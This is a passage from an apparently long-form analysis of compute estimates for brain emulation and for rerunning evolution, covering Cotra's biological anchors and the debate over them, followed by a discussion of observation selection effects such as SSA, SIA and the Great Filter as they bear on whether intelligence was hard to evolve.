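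Carlsmith's figures assume that the right software already exists, though he says it may be very hard to create. An emulation would copy that software from the brain, but would need more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron, using models with one or five compartments. At those rates, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The table compares these figures with Sandberg and Bostrom's higher ones.

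The last column of the table gives the electric power each would need at the efficiency of the best supercomputers of 2025, about 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per watt.

| What the computer does | FLOP/s | Power at 2025 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the brain's performance (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 14 kilowatts |
| Simulates simplified neurons (2025 rates, scaled up) | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.4–4 megawatts |
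| Simulates spiking neurons, level 4 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 14 megawatts |
| Tracks currents in parts of each neuron, level 5 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 140 gigawatts |
| Tracks chemical concentrations, level 6 | 10<sup>25</sup> | About seven times the world's energy use |
| Tracks single molecules, level 10 | 10<sup>43</sup> | Several hundred thousand Suns |

The fastest scientific supercomputer at the end of 2025 ran at about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate the hardware for a level 4 emulation already exists. In 2008 they projected that it would arrive by 2019, but supercomputers did not pass 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s until 2022. If the trend had continued as they assumed, level 5 would be within reach around 2033, level 6 around 2044 and the simulation of single molecules in 2111. The last projection will probably fail, because no plausible gain in efficiency would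 make up for a power shortfall equal to the output of hundreds of thousands of Suns.

Memory and communication between chips are bigger bottlenecks than arithmetic. Simulating a mouse brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which a single modern AI chip can supply, but it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has less than 0.3 terabytes. Spreading the simulation over many chips means constantly sending spikes between them. This probably explains much of why the cerebellum simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, since on the per-neuron rates above, its computer lacked arithmetic speed by a factor of only 2 to 24. These problems look solvable with purpose-built chips, unlike the question of what the chips should calculate.

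### Decades or centuries

Predictions of quick success have not come true so far. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, said his field could build a model of the human brain within ten years. Fifteen years later, the project's largest model of cortex had about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. The March 2026 news article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that the makers of the virtual fly now want a full emulation of a mouse brain within two years, a timeline it calls ambitious. The emulation would require a map of the mouse brain that doesn't exist, and twenty of the best microscopes would need four years just to image the brain. Preserving Hope reports that much of the fly neuroscience community had thought even an uploaded fly was probably decades away.

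The falling cost of mapping neurons gives a rough idea of when mapping a human brain, a necessary step towards emulating one, might become affordable. Between 1986 and 2025 the cost fell from $16,500 to $100 per neuron, or by a factor of ten about every 18 years. At $100 each, mapping all the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Doing it for under a billion dollars would require a price of about one cent per neuron, which would be reached around 2095 at the historical rate. A government willing to spend $250 billion, roughly the cost of the Apollo programme in today's money, could afford about $3 per neuron and might start around 2050.

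This extrapolation uses only two prices, and the true starting price is higher because human neurons are bigger and more tangled than those of worms and fish. But better AI could make proofreading nearly free. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and a field that small could grow quickly if somebody showed that a fly or mouse emulation worked.

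Emulating a human brain by 2050 would therefore require mapping to become much cheaper and researchers to find a reliable way to infer what neurons do from how they look. Neither has happened yet. Emulation by then is possible, but nobody has good grounds to expect it. Chalmers's premise allows much more time. Electron microscopes and electronic computers did not exist in 1926, and another two or three centuries is plenty of time for scanning to become thousands of times cheaper.

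The main risk to the premise over that period is still the level of detail an emulation needs. Shiu's fly model is mild evidence that a coarse model can be enough, and a proper worm or zebrafish emulation would be stronger evidence. If levels 4 to 6 are enough, as most participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought, emulation within centuries looks more likely than not.

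## How much computation evolution used

Emulating a brain might take about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, which the largest computers already supply. Evolving a mind on a computer would take much more, because the computer would also have to do the work of natural selection. The argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes that computers will be able to do this before long, so it needs an estimate of how much computation that work would take. Shulman and Bostrom made an estimate in 2012 based on the number of neurons, and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made one in 2020 based mostly on the number of worms.

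### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom leave out everything that happened before animals had nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Much of evolution's search may have gone into the chemistry that powers cells, but computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent that chemistry. Starting with nervous systems greatly reduces the number of organisms to consider, since about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, but only about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. The computer scientist Eric Baum objected to starting so late, arguing that the organisation of the genome, which is older than neurons, was a valuable way of representing designs for evolution to search through. If he is right, an engineer who skips the first three billion years has to supply an equally good representation.

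Scoring usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm. Scoring a brain probably requires simulating its growth, learning and behaviour, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. They assume 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, for a total of 10<sup>24</sup>. This is generous, because although a honeybee has nearly a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, most insects are smaller and may have only a few thousand. They then multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (tiny crustaceans) and other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. Humans barely affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> people with fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each, or less than a ten-millionth of all neurons.

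The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. Shulman and Bostrom take their estimates from the brain emulation roadmap and consider a computer that simulates a billion years of evolution in one year. This multiplies the computing rate needed to simulate 10<sup>25</sup> neurons in real time by 10<sup>9</sup>. The last two columns below follow from their inputs.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
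|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10<sup>34</sup>–10<sup>35</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10<sup>9</sup>–10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup>–10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

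The paper gives the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The upper figure matches the table, but the lower one appears to be a mistake. At 1 FLOP/s each, 10<sup>25</sup> neurons running a billion times faster than biological neurons need 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s, a thousand times the printed figure. Shulman and Bostrom get their lowest estimate per neuron by reducing the computation for a very simple simulated neuron by two or three orders of magnitude. Applying the three-order reduction twice would give exactly 10<sup>31</sup>, which may be how the error arose.

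The correction strengthens their argument that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. At the rate they report, the speed of the fastest supercomputer would rise over a century from the 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s of their day to about 10<sup>31</sup>. That is just about enough for the printed low estimate, which assumes very abstract neurons, but three orders of magnitude short of the corrected one. They allow that more hardware, specialised chips or a longer run could add a few more orders, which could bring the corrected low estimate within reach, but not the high one.

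### Cotra's evolution anchor

In Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the question is when somebody will be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different target from human-level AI, though probably a similar one. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made several estimates of the computation needed, each anchored to something in biology. The highest is the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history:

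10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s per animal = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

Animals diverged from other complex life about 600 million years, or 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, ago, and she rounds this down. Her formula treats every animal as a nematode, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> nematodes are alive at any time. She uses tiny animals to stand in for the average ancestor because they were probably about as numerous for nearly all of evolutionary history as they are now, while there were no people for nearly all of it. Even today, seven billion people at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10<sup>25</sup>.

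Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates for a computer that runs for one year, or about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so their corrected low end comes to 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in total, only three times Cotra's figure. The agreement is partly luck. If a typical nematode has about 300 neurons, as *C. elegans* does, the nematodes in Cotra's estimate have 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> neurons in total, and her figure works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom count about thirty times as many neurons but assume a thirtieth of the computation for each. Using Cotra's rate per neuron, their total would be about 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP.

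The computation needed per neuron is the least certain number in either calculation. As with brain emulation, it depends on how much detail has to be simulated. Modellers of mouse brains use at least 300,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which would raise Cotra's total to 10<sup>45</sup>. But an engineer evolving an artificial system could use units much simpler than animal neurons if networks of them can learn and behave intelligently, so the lower figures are more relevant here than they were for emulation.

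These totals are far larger than the amount of computation AI companies use for training, the stage in which a computer adjusts a model's internal settings until the model performs well.

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training Google's language model PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Largest training runs of 2025, by public estimates | A few times 10<sup>26</sup> |
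| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Cotra's three neural network anchors | 10<sup>31</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Cotra's genome anchor | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest to most detailed neurons | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, which Cotra raised by several orders of magnitude, partly because AI models need far more data than a child does. For the neural network anchors, she estimated how much training a model would need if it ran on about ten times the brain's computing power. For the genome anchor, she assumed that such a model could have as few parameters as the human genome has bytes.

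Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, put the gap between PaLM and the evolution anchor at 17 orders of magnitude. For the largest training runs of 2025, the gap was 14 or 15 orders. Newer runs may be bigger, but even a data centre that drew a gigawatt for a whole year, at the efficiency of the best supercomputers of 2025, would perform only about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. AI chips do less precise arithmetic and might manage ten times more, which would still leave a gap of nearly 13 orders.

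### Simulating the surroundings

Both estimates cover only what happens inside nervous systems. Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a rerun of evolution also has to simulate the animals' environment. Similarly, a program that learns Go by practising needs a simulated board. Sempere didn't know how rich the environment would have to be to produce intelligence. The video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, while a supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s can simulate the Earth's atmosphere only roughly, and the atmosphere is just part of the planet.

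*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects estimates of how much computation evolution used. It is a draft from a part-time mentorship project, but it shows that the estimates vary widely.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems only | Cotra | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Nervous systems and a game-like world | Sempere's figures | 10<sup>41</sup>, since the world adds only 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> or more |
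| The whole Earth, limited by its energy supply | Ege Erdil | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| The whole Earth, molecule by molecule | A blogger called meanderingmoose | 10<sup>60</sup> |

The negligible addition is the computation needed to run a single copy of Minecraft for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which 10<sup>21</sup> worms would have to share. If each worm had its own copy, running them all would take 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP, more than ten million times the computation for the worms' brains.

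A more sensible test is whether the surroundings could be simulated with as much computation as the neurons, which would only double the total. That allows 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, it gives each 10-metre by 10-metre plot 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, enough to run four copies of Minecraft. This looks adequate for animals the size of a dog but meagre for worms, because about 200 million of them would share each plot. Whether the surroundings would need much more computation therefore depends largely on whether worms' experiences have to be realistic, and an engineer trying to evolve intelligence might well leave worms out.

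Erdil's estimate is based on physics. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. The Earth absorbs roughly 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, enough to erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>53</sup> bits in 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. The online question *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* starts from a limit of this kind and lowers it by many orders of magnitude.

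Since living things are much less efficient than the Landauer limit, Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain and of the whole human body instead. These gave totals of 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, and they proposed the lower one as an upper bound. It's reassuring that their result is so close to Cotra's, but "upper bound" is too strong. A brain that uses 20 watts to perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, so the first total implies about 10<sup>27</sup> joules. That is a millionth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbed over the period. Plants capture around a thousandth of the sunlight and animals get some fraction of that, so if animals got a hundred-thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the sunlight, the total would pass 10<sup>41</sup>.

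Ahuja and Schmidt originally hoped to settle Sempere's question, but gave up after about 15 hours of trying to work out the least detailed world that could give rise to intelligence. One of their reasons helps explain why the estimates disagree so much. The amount of computation evolution used is different from the amount people would need to evolve intelligence on a computer, because nature didn't have to calculate the Earth's weather, soil and predators. Erdil's figure is an attempt at an upper limit on what nature could have computed, while 10<sup>60</sup> is what a computer would need to imitate nature in great detail, so both could be right.

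10<sup>60</sup> is almost certainly far more computation than engineers would need. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and testing an animal's abilities might take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. They also consider giving the evolving creatures robot bodies, so that the real world could serve as the environment and would not have to be simulated. But robots would live at the pace of the real world, and important evolutionary changes might then take millions of years. Cotra expected that running an environment would continue to take about as much computation as running the model in it, as it did for the game-playing AI of the time. That is plausible for the kind of world an engineer would choose, but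 it is a guess, because nobody has evolved general intelligence in a simulated world and so nobody knows what such a world must contain.

### What engineers could leave out

Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, so much of the computation in these totals contributed nothing to it. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of being clever. In very dangerous places, animals die before they can benefit from what they learn, so selection for learning is weak. A great deal of selection also went into unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems, in which each side must keep changing just to keep up with the other.

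Natural selection is also an inefficient search. It keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers before, and it can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists further away. An engineer could notice this and widen the search for a while, or use progressively harder intelligence tests. Cotra adds that natural populations were as large as their food supply allowed, which was probably far larger than an efficient search needs. Whether an animal leaves offspring also depends heavily on chance, so it is a noisier measure of the relevant abilities than the tests an engineer could use.

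A rough calculation suggests how much computation evolution may have wasted. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, which limits how much information about building people natural selection could have stored in it. If evolution used 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, it performed more than 10<sup>31</sup> operations for every bit it kept. But this ratio doesn't prove that a better search would take little computation. Guessing a random password of a few dozen bits can also take trillions of attempts, and there is no quicker way to find it.

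Most of the animals in the totals were not our ancestors. If an engineer had to simulate only a billion animals at a time, each with a brain a ten-thousandth as powerful as a person's, they would perform 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, a reduction of five orders of magnitude. But we know which lineage became intelligent only because it already has, and an engineer starting a search couldn't tell which branches to abandon.

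Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The largest of these is possible only if the starting total is near the top of their range. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off Cotra's total of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP leaves 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which is ten seconds of activity in one human brain and too little to raise and test a mind. If a successful candidate has to go through something like a human upbringing, at about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an engineer could save at most 17 orders of magnitude. A system that learns much more efficiently than people do could need less computation than that upbringing, but nothing in evolutionary history suggests how to build one.

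Many AI researchers would drop evolutionary algorithms altogether. The usual way to train a neural network today is gradient descent, which calculates the direction to change each adjustable setting to improve the result. In natural selection, the only feedback is which animals left descendants. One critic on Ahuja and Schmidt's list, Marius Hobbhahn, thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he cut the weight on Cotra's evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. Another, Jennifer Lin, pointed out that counting neurons leaves out some of the computation needed. Evolution searched through possible kinds of brain, and engineers have to give their search a similarly rich set of designs to explore. She didn't say how much computation that would add.

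### A forecast or a limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from numbers like these. He made his case in a December 2021 essay, which Scott Alexander reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky points out that a brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and computers use energy differently. He argues that AI systems will "also consume computations in a very different way from brains", and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know so little about how either one turns computation into thought.

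Alexander illustrates the objection with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to predict when ships will travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and extrapolates the growth of ocean liners until they are as big as the Moon. A real case is Moravec's 1988 prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Computers reached his projected power slightly ahead of schedule, but human-level AI did not appear.

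Cotra assumed that better algorithms would gradually reduce the computation needed. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander describes the quantity in her forecast as effective FLOP, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently AI developers can use it. Yudkowsky thought that AI doesn't progress through such gradual savings. If algorithms became more efficient by a modest factor every few years, the techniques of 2006 should have been enough to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. He didn't believe this, and argued that new methods do things the old ones couldn't do with any realistic amount of computing power. Nobody, in his view, can say in advance when the next such method will come or how much computation it will use.

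Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra was estimating when one brute-force way of building advanced AI would become affordable, not predicting how people would build it, as Yudkowsky had assumed. If there is a cheaper way, Karnofsky argued, somebody will probably find it sooner, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on how long advanced AI will take. He was addressing people who assume that such AI is far off, and he granted that the biological figures give no reason to change their mind to someone who already expects it soon for other reasons.

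On this reading, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to about the evolution anchor. Yudkowsky thought the right amount of training lay somewhere between that of evolution, which he saw as blind chance, and that of a childhood, in which an efficient learner gets as much as it can from its experience. He expected new methods to move AI away from evolution's amount and towards a childhood's. Both would therefore expect the first advanced AI to take much less than 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Yudkowsky replied that the soft limit holds only if brute force works at all. He suspected that scaled-up versions of the language models of 2021 would level off at about the standard of GPT-4, which didn't yet exist. Later systems have gone well beyond GPT-4, though new training methods contributed as well as scale.

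Evolution did produce intelligence, so doubts about whether the method works apply less to the evolution anchor than to Cotra's others. But 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP of just any computation isn't enough. A computer that used that much to multiply random numbers would learn nothing. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, in a discussion that Astral Codex Ten reprints, identified the assumption that makes biology's computation an upper limit on the computation needed, which is that researchers always find roughly the best algorithm for their computing power soon after they get it. If so, they will match biology by the time they have as much computation as biology used, or earlier if biology's algorithm was a poor one. She was suspicious of part of this, the idea that performance rises smoothly with computation across very different algorithms.

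Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2012 paper with Bostrom, defended the emphasis on computing power in the same discussion. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the amount of human research by only a few, and he thought hardware explained more of the progress. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said that with modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have let the team win at less than a thousandth of the cost, so hardware mattered more. But Christiano added that software matters far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs can't reach it however much computation they get.

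The second half of the example matters more for evolution. No program had reached human level when these arguments began, so people who compare AI with evolution are in the position of someone in 1995 asking about 2015. A team with evolution's computing power and poor algorithms might get nowhere. The evolution anchor is therefore an upper limit on the computation needed only for people who can also run a search about as good as natural selection, in an environment about as instructive as the Earth. Sempere accepted that a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people, so he had found the anchor unusually persuasive. He trusted it less once he noticed that the total left out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

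### What a rerun would cost

At the efficiency of the best supercomputers of 2025, a run of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in an hour. The table shows the effect of various savings, assuming that simulating the world takes little computation and that evolution wasn't lucky.

| Orders of magnitude saved | FLOP left | Energy needed, compared with present world energy use |
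|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 billion years |
| 5 | 10<sup>36</sup> | 20,000 years |
| 10 | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 months |
| 14 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 12 minutes, or a 450-megawatt data centre for a year |

Better chips will help only up to a point. If a chip erases about a thousand bits per operation, then even at the Landauer limit, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would take about 500 years of the world's present energy use, unless engineers find a way to compute without erasing information. So the premise that computers will soon be able to match everything natural selection did, taken literally, is probably false, even with very simple neuron models.

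The premise is more plausible if engineers can save a lot of computation. Cotra thought that better algorithms could reduce the evolution anchor by about five orders of magnitude by 2100, to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. She also assumed, as Epoch AI explains, that computation would become up to a million times cheaper and that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's annual output on a single run. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. At a millionth of that price, 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP would cost $10 trillion. If the American economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its output in 2100 will be somewhat under $3 trillion. Rerunning evolution would then be several times too expensive, but it would be affordable if any one of these guesses were too pessimistic by an order of magnitude.

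With savings of ten orders of magnitude, an ambitious government could afford to rerun evolution within decades. Nobody has shown that such savings are possible, but evolution was inefficient in enough ways that they are not far-fetched. If simple neurons aren't enough, using neurons that take 1,000 FLOP/s each would raise the computation needed by three or four orders of magnitude. If evolution succeeded only by luck, the computation needed would rise by an unknown amount. A supporter of the argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore has to believe that people can design a search at least ten billion times more efficient than natural selection was.

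## Why evolution's success may be a poor guide: observation selection effects

If evolution produced intelligence on Earth only by luck, even an efficient rerun would probably fail. Earth's history can't rule this out, because it is a biased sample: we could only have come from a planet where intelligence evolved.

### What every evolved civilisation would find

This bias is an observation selection effect, which arises because observers can see only situations that contain observers. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, starts with an example of ordinary selection bias, a fishing net that lets small fish escape. Someone who measures the catch learns nothing about how many small fish are in the lake. Our existence filters what we can observe in a similar way, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study their history.

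In his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Carl Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, and we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth if it were extremely hard to evolve, so we can reasonably conclude that it isn't. The same reasoning is suspect for intelligence, because intelligent creatures always find that intelligence has evolved on their planet, however hard it was.

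Shulman and Bostrom compare Hard Intelligence, in which one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces human-level minds, with Non-hard Intelligence, in which most do. They point out that in both scenarios, every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. So the bare fact that we evolved doesn't seem to show which scenario is true.

Some philosophers still disagree, and the dispute is about whether finding that you exist is more like hearing that somebody has won a lottery or finding that you have won it yourself. If you hear that somebody has won, you learn little about the odds, because a large enough lottery will have a winner even when each ticket has a tiny chance. If you find that you have won, you have some reason to suspect that winning tickets are common.

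### Ten people or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main rules for such cases with a story they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or contact the other rooms. God explains this setup to everyone, and you then find that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

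Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of a chosen class of observers, the reference class. Take the class to be everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because somebody exists either way. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only ten people in a thousand are, or 1%. Bayes's rule, which weights each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted what you found, then gives

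P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist. You multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people who would be in your situation if it were true, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. Before you learn your room number, ten people would be in your situation if the coin landed heads and a thousand if it landed tails, so tails is a hundred times as likely. Once you know you are in one of the first ten rooms, ten people would be in your situation either way, so the probability of heads returns to one half.

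| | Chance of heads before you learn your room number | Chance of heads after you learn it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone created as the reference class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The room number is equally strong evidence under both rules. They disagree about what you should have believed before you learned it.

Shulman also gives an example on which supporters of SIA and SSA agree. A radio show tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Both sides accept this because you existed either way and might not have been called. Supporters of SIA think that existing is like getting the call. Supporters of SSA reply that nobody existed beforehand, waiting to find out whether they would be created.

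Philosophers have the same disagreement about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory of Monday in between. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Adam Elga argued for one third, which corresponds to SIA because tails produces two awakenings and heads only one. David Lewis argued for one half, since she knew in advance that she would wake up and learns nothing new by waking.

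### Evolution under SSA

The coin-toss reasoning also applies to evolution. Suppose you start out thinking that Hard and Non-hard Intelligence are equally likely, and your reference class is evolved intelligent beings. Under both hypotheses, every member of this class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet. Under SSA, the fact that we evolved is therefore equally probable on either hypothesis, and on its own it leaves your probabilities at one half each.

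This neutrality depends on the size of the universe. SSA treats you as a random sample from the observers who exist, so it rules out any hypothesis on which there are none. Hard Intelligence therefore survives only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Suppose you give Hard Intelligence a probability of one half, and you think there is a 50% chance that the universe is that big, whichever scenario is true. Then half of the probability you gave to Hard Intelligence is ruled out. Once the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, Hard Intelligence has a probability of one third. Someone who was already sure that the universe is infinite wouldn't change their mind.

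SSA still lets us learn from traits that our ancestors didn't need. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the biological form of sonar. If you initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first, by the same arithmetic as in the coin toss.

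But the effect can hide the role of luck at any point in our history. Shulman and Bostrom list the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics as things that might be far rarer than they appear to us. Luck in the design of nervous systems is the most likely of these to make human-level AI harder for engineers to build.

### Evolution under SIA

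SIA, by contrast, weights each scenario by its number of observers like us. If you start with even odds, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets would produce such observers. Even if biologists then found evidence favoring Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion, the odds against it would still be 10<sup>976</sup> to 1. Shulman and Bostrom remark that an SIA user should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't Hard.

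The calculation assumes a finite number of observers. In an infinite universe, both scenarios contain infinitely many people like us, so neither total is larger. Shulman and Bostrom note that both rules then need a measure for comparing infinite populations, such as the number of observers in an average region of space. That measure favors Non-hard Intelligence by the same factor, but choosing a measure is a further assumption.

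SIA also doesn't simply favour hypotheses that make intelligence easier to evolve, because only observers in a situation like ours count. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, there would be many civilisations, but few would have taken that long.

A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose intelligence evolves in a single step that has the same chance of happening each year. Civilisations that arise when their planet is as old as ours are most common if the average wait for that step is 4.5 billion years, the age of the Earth. If the average wait were a trillion years, they would be about eighty times rarer. If it were a hundred million years, they would be more than 10<sup>17</sup> times rarer, because nearly every planet would have produced its civilisation long before. So our late arrival, combined with SIA,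 favours an intermediate difficulty, in which intelligence usually takes several billion years and appears on many living planets but not all.

### An empty sky and simulated people

Another complication is that we see no aliens. If intelligent life were common, some of it might have colonised the Earth before we evolved, or made itself visible. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. It could lie in our past, if intelligence hardly ever evolves, or in our future, if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves or can't travel between stars.

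SIA favours a filter in our future, since that allows many more people in our position. If you give a future filter a probability of only 0.1%, but it implies a million times as many civilisations like ours, SIA multiplies its odds by a million and raises its probability to about 99.9%. This preserves the evolutionary argument, because intelligence could evolve easily and the sky could still be empty, but it also means that something probably stops civilisations like ours before they spread through space.

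Katja Grace argued, however, that SIA can also be a reason to doubt that anyone builds advanced AI. Such AI should be better than people at crossing interstellar space, so if SIA implies that civilisations like ours almost never do so, it should also lower our confidence that they build it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the size of this effect depends on how plausible other explanations of the empty sky are. For example, if AI systems could reach the stars but for some reason never went, the empty sky would not be evidence against AI.

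Later work has made these arguments more quantitative. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook applied both SIA and SSA to a model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand at close to the speed of light and visibly change the space they occupy. Of the possible worlds his simulation drew at random, one fitted best under both rules. In that world, intelligence depended on five very unlikely steps, each taking 75 billion years on average, and only about 2.5% of civilisations like ours went on to expand.

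In that world, Cook's model adds 1.5 billion years of unavoidable delays, which leaves a planet like the Earth about four billion years to complete the five steps. Its chance of doing so is roughly (4/75)<sup>5</sup>/120, or one in 300 million. This is far higher than the one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of Hard Intelligence, but far lower than the "most planets" of Non-hard Intelligence. It comes from a single well-fitting world in a model with many adjustable assumptions, so it shows only that the evidence allows such odds.

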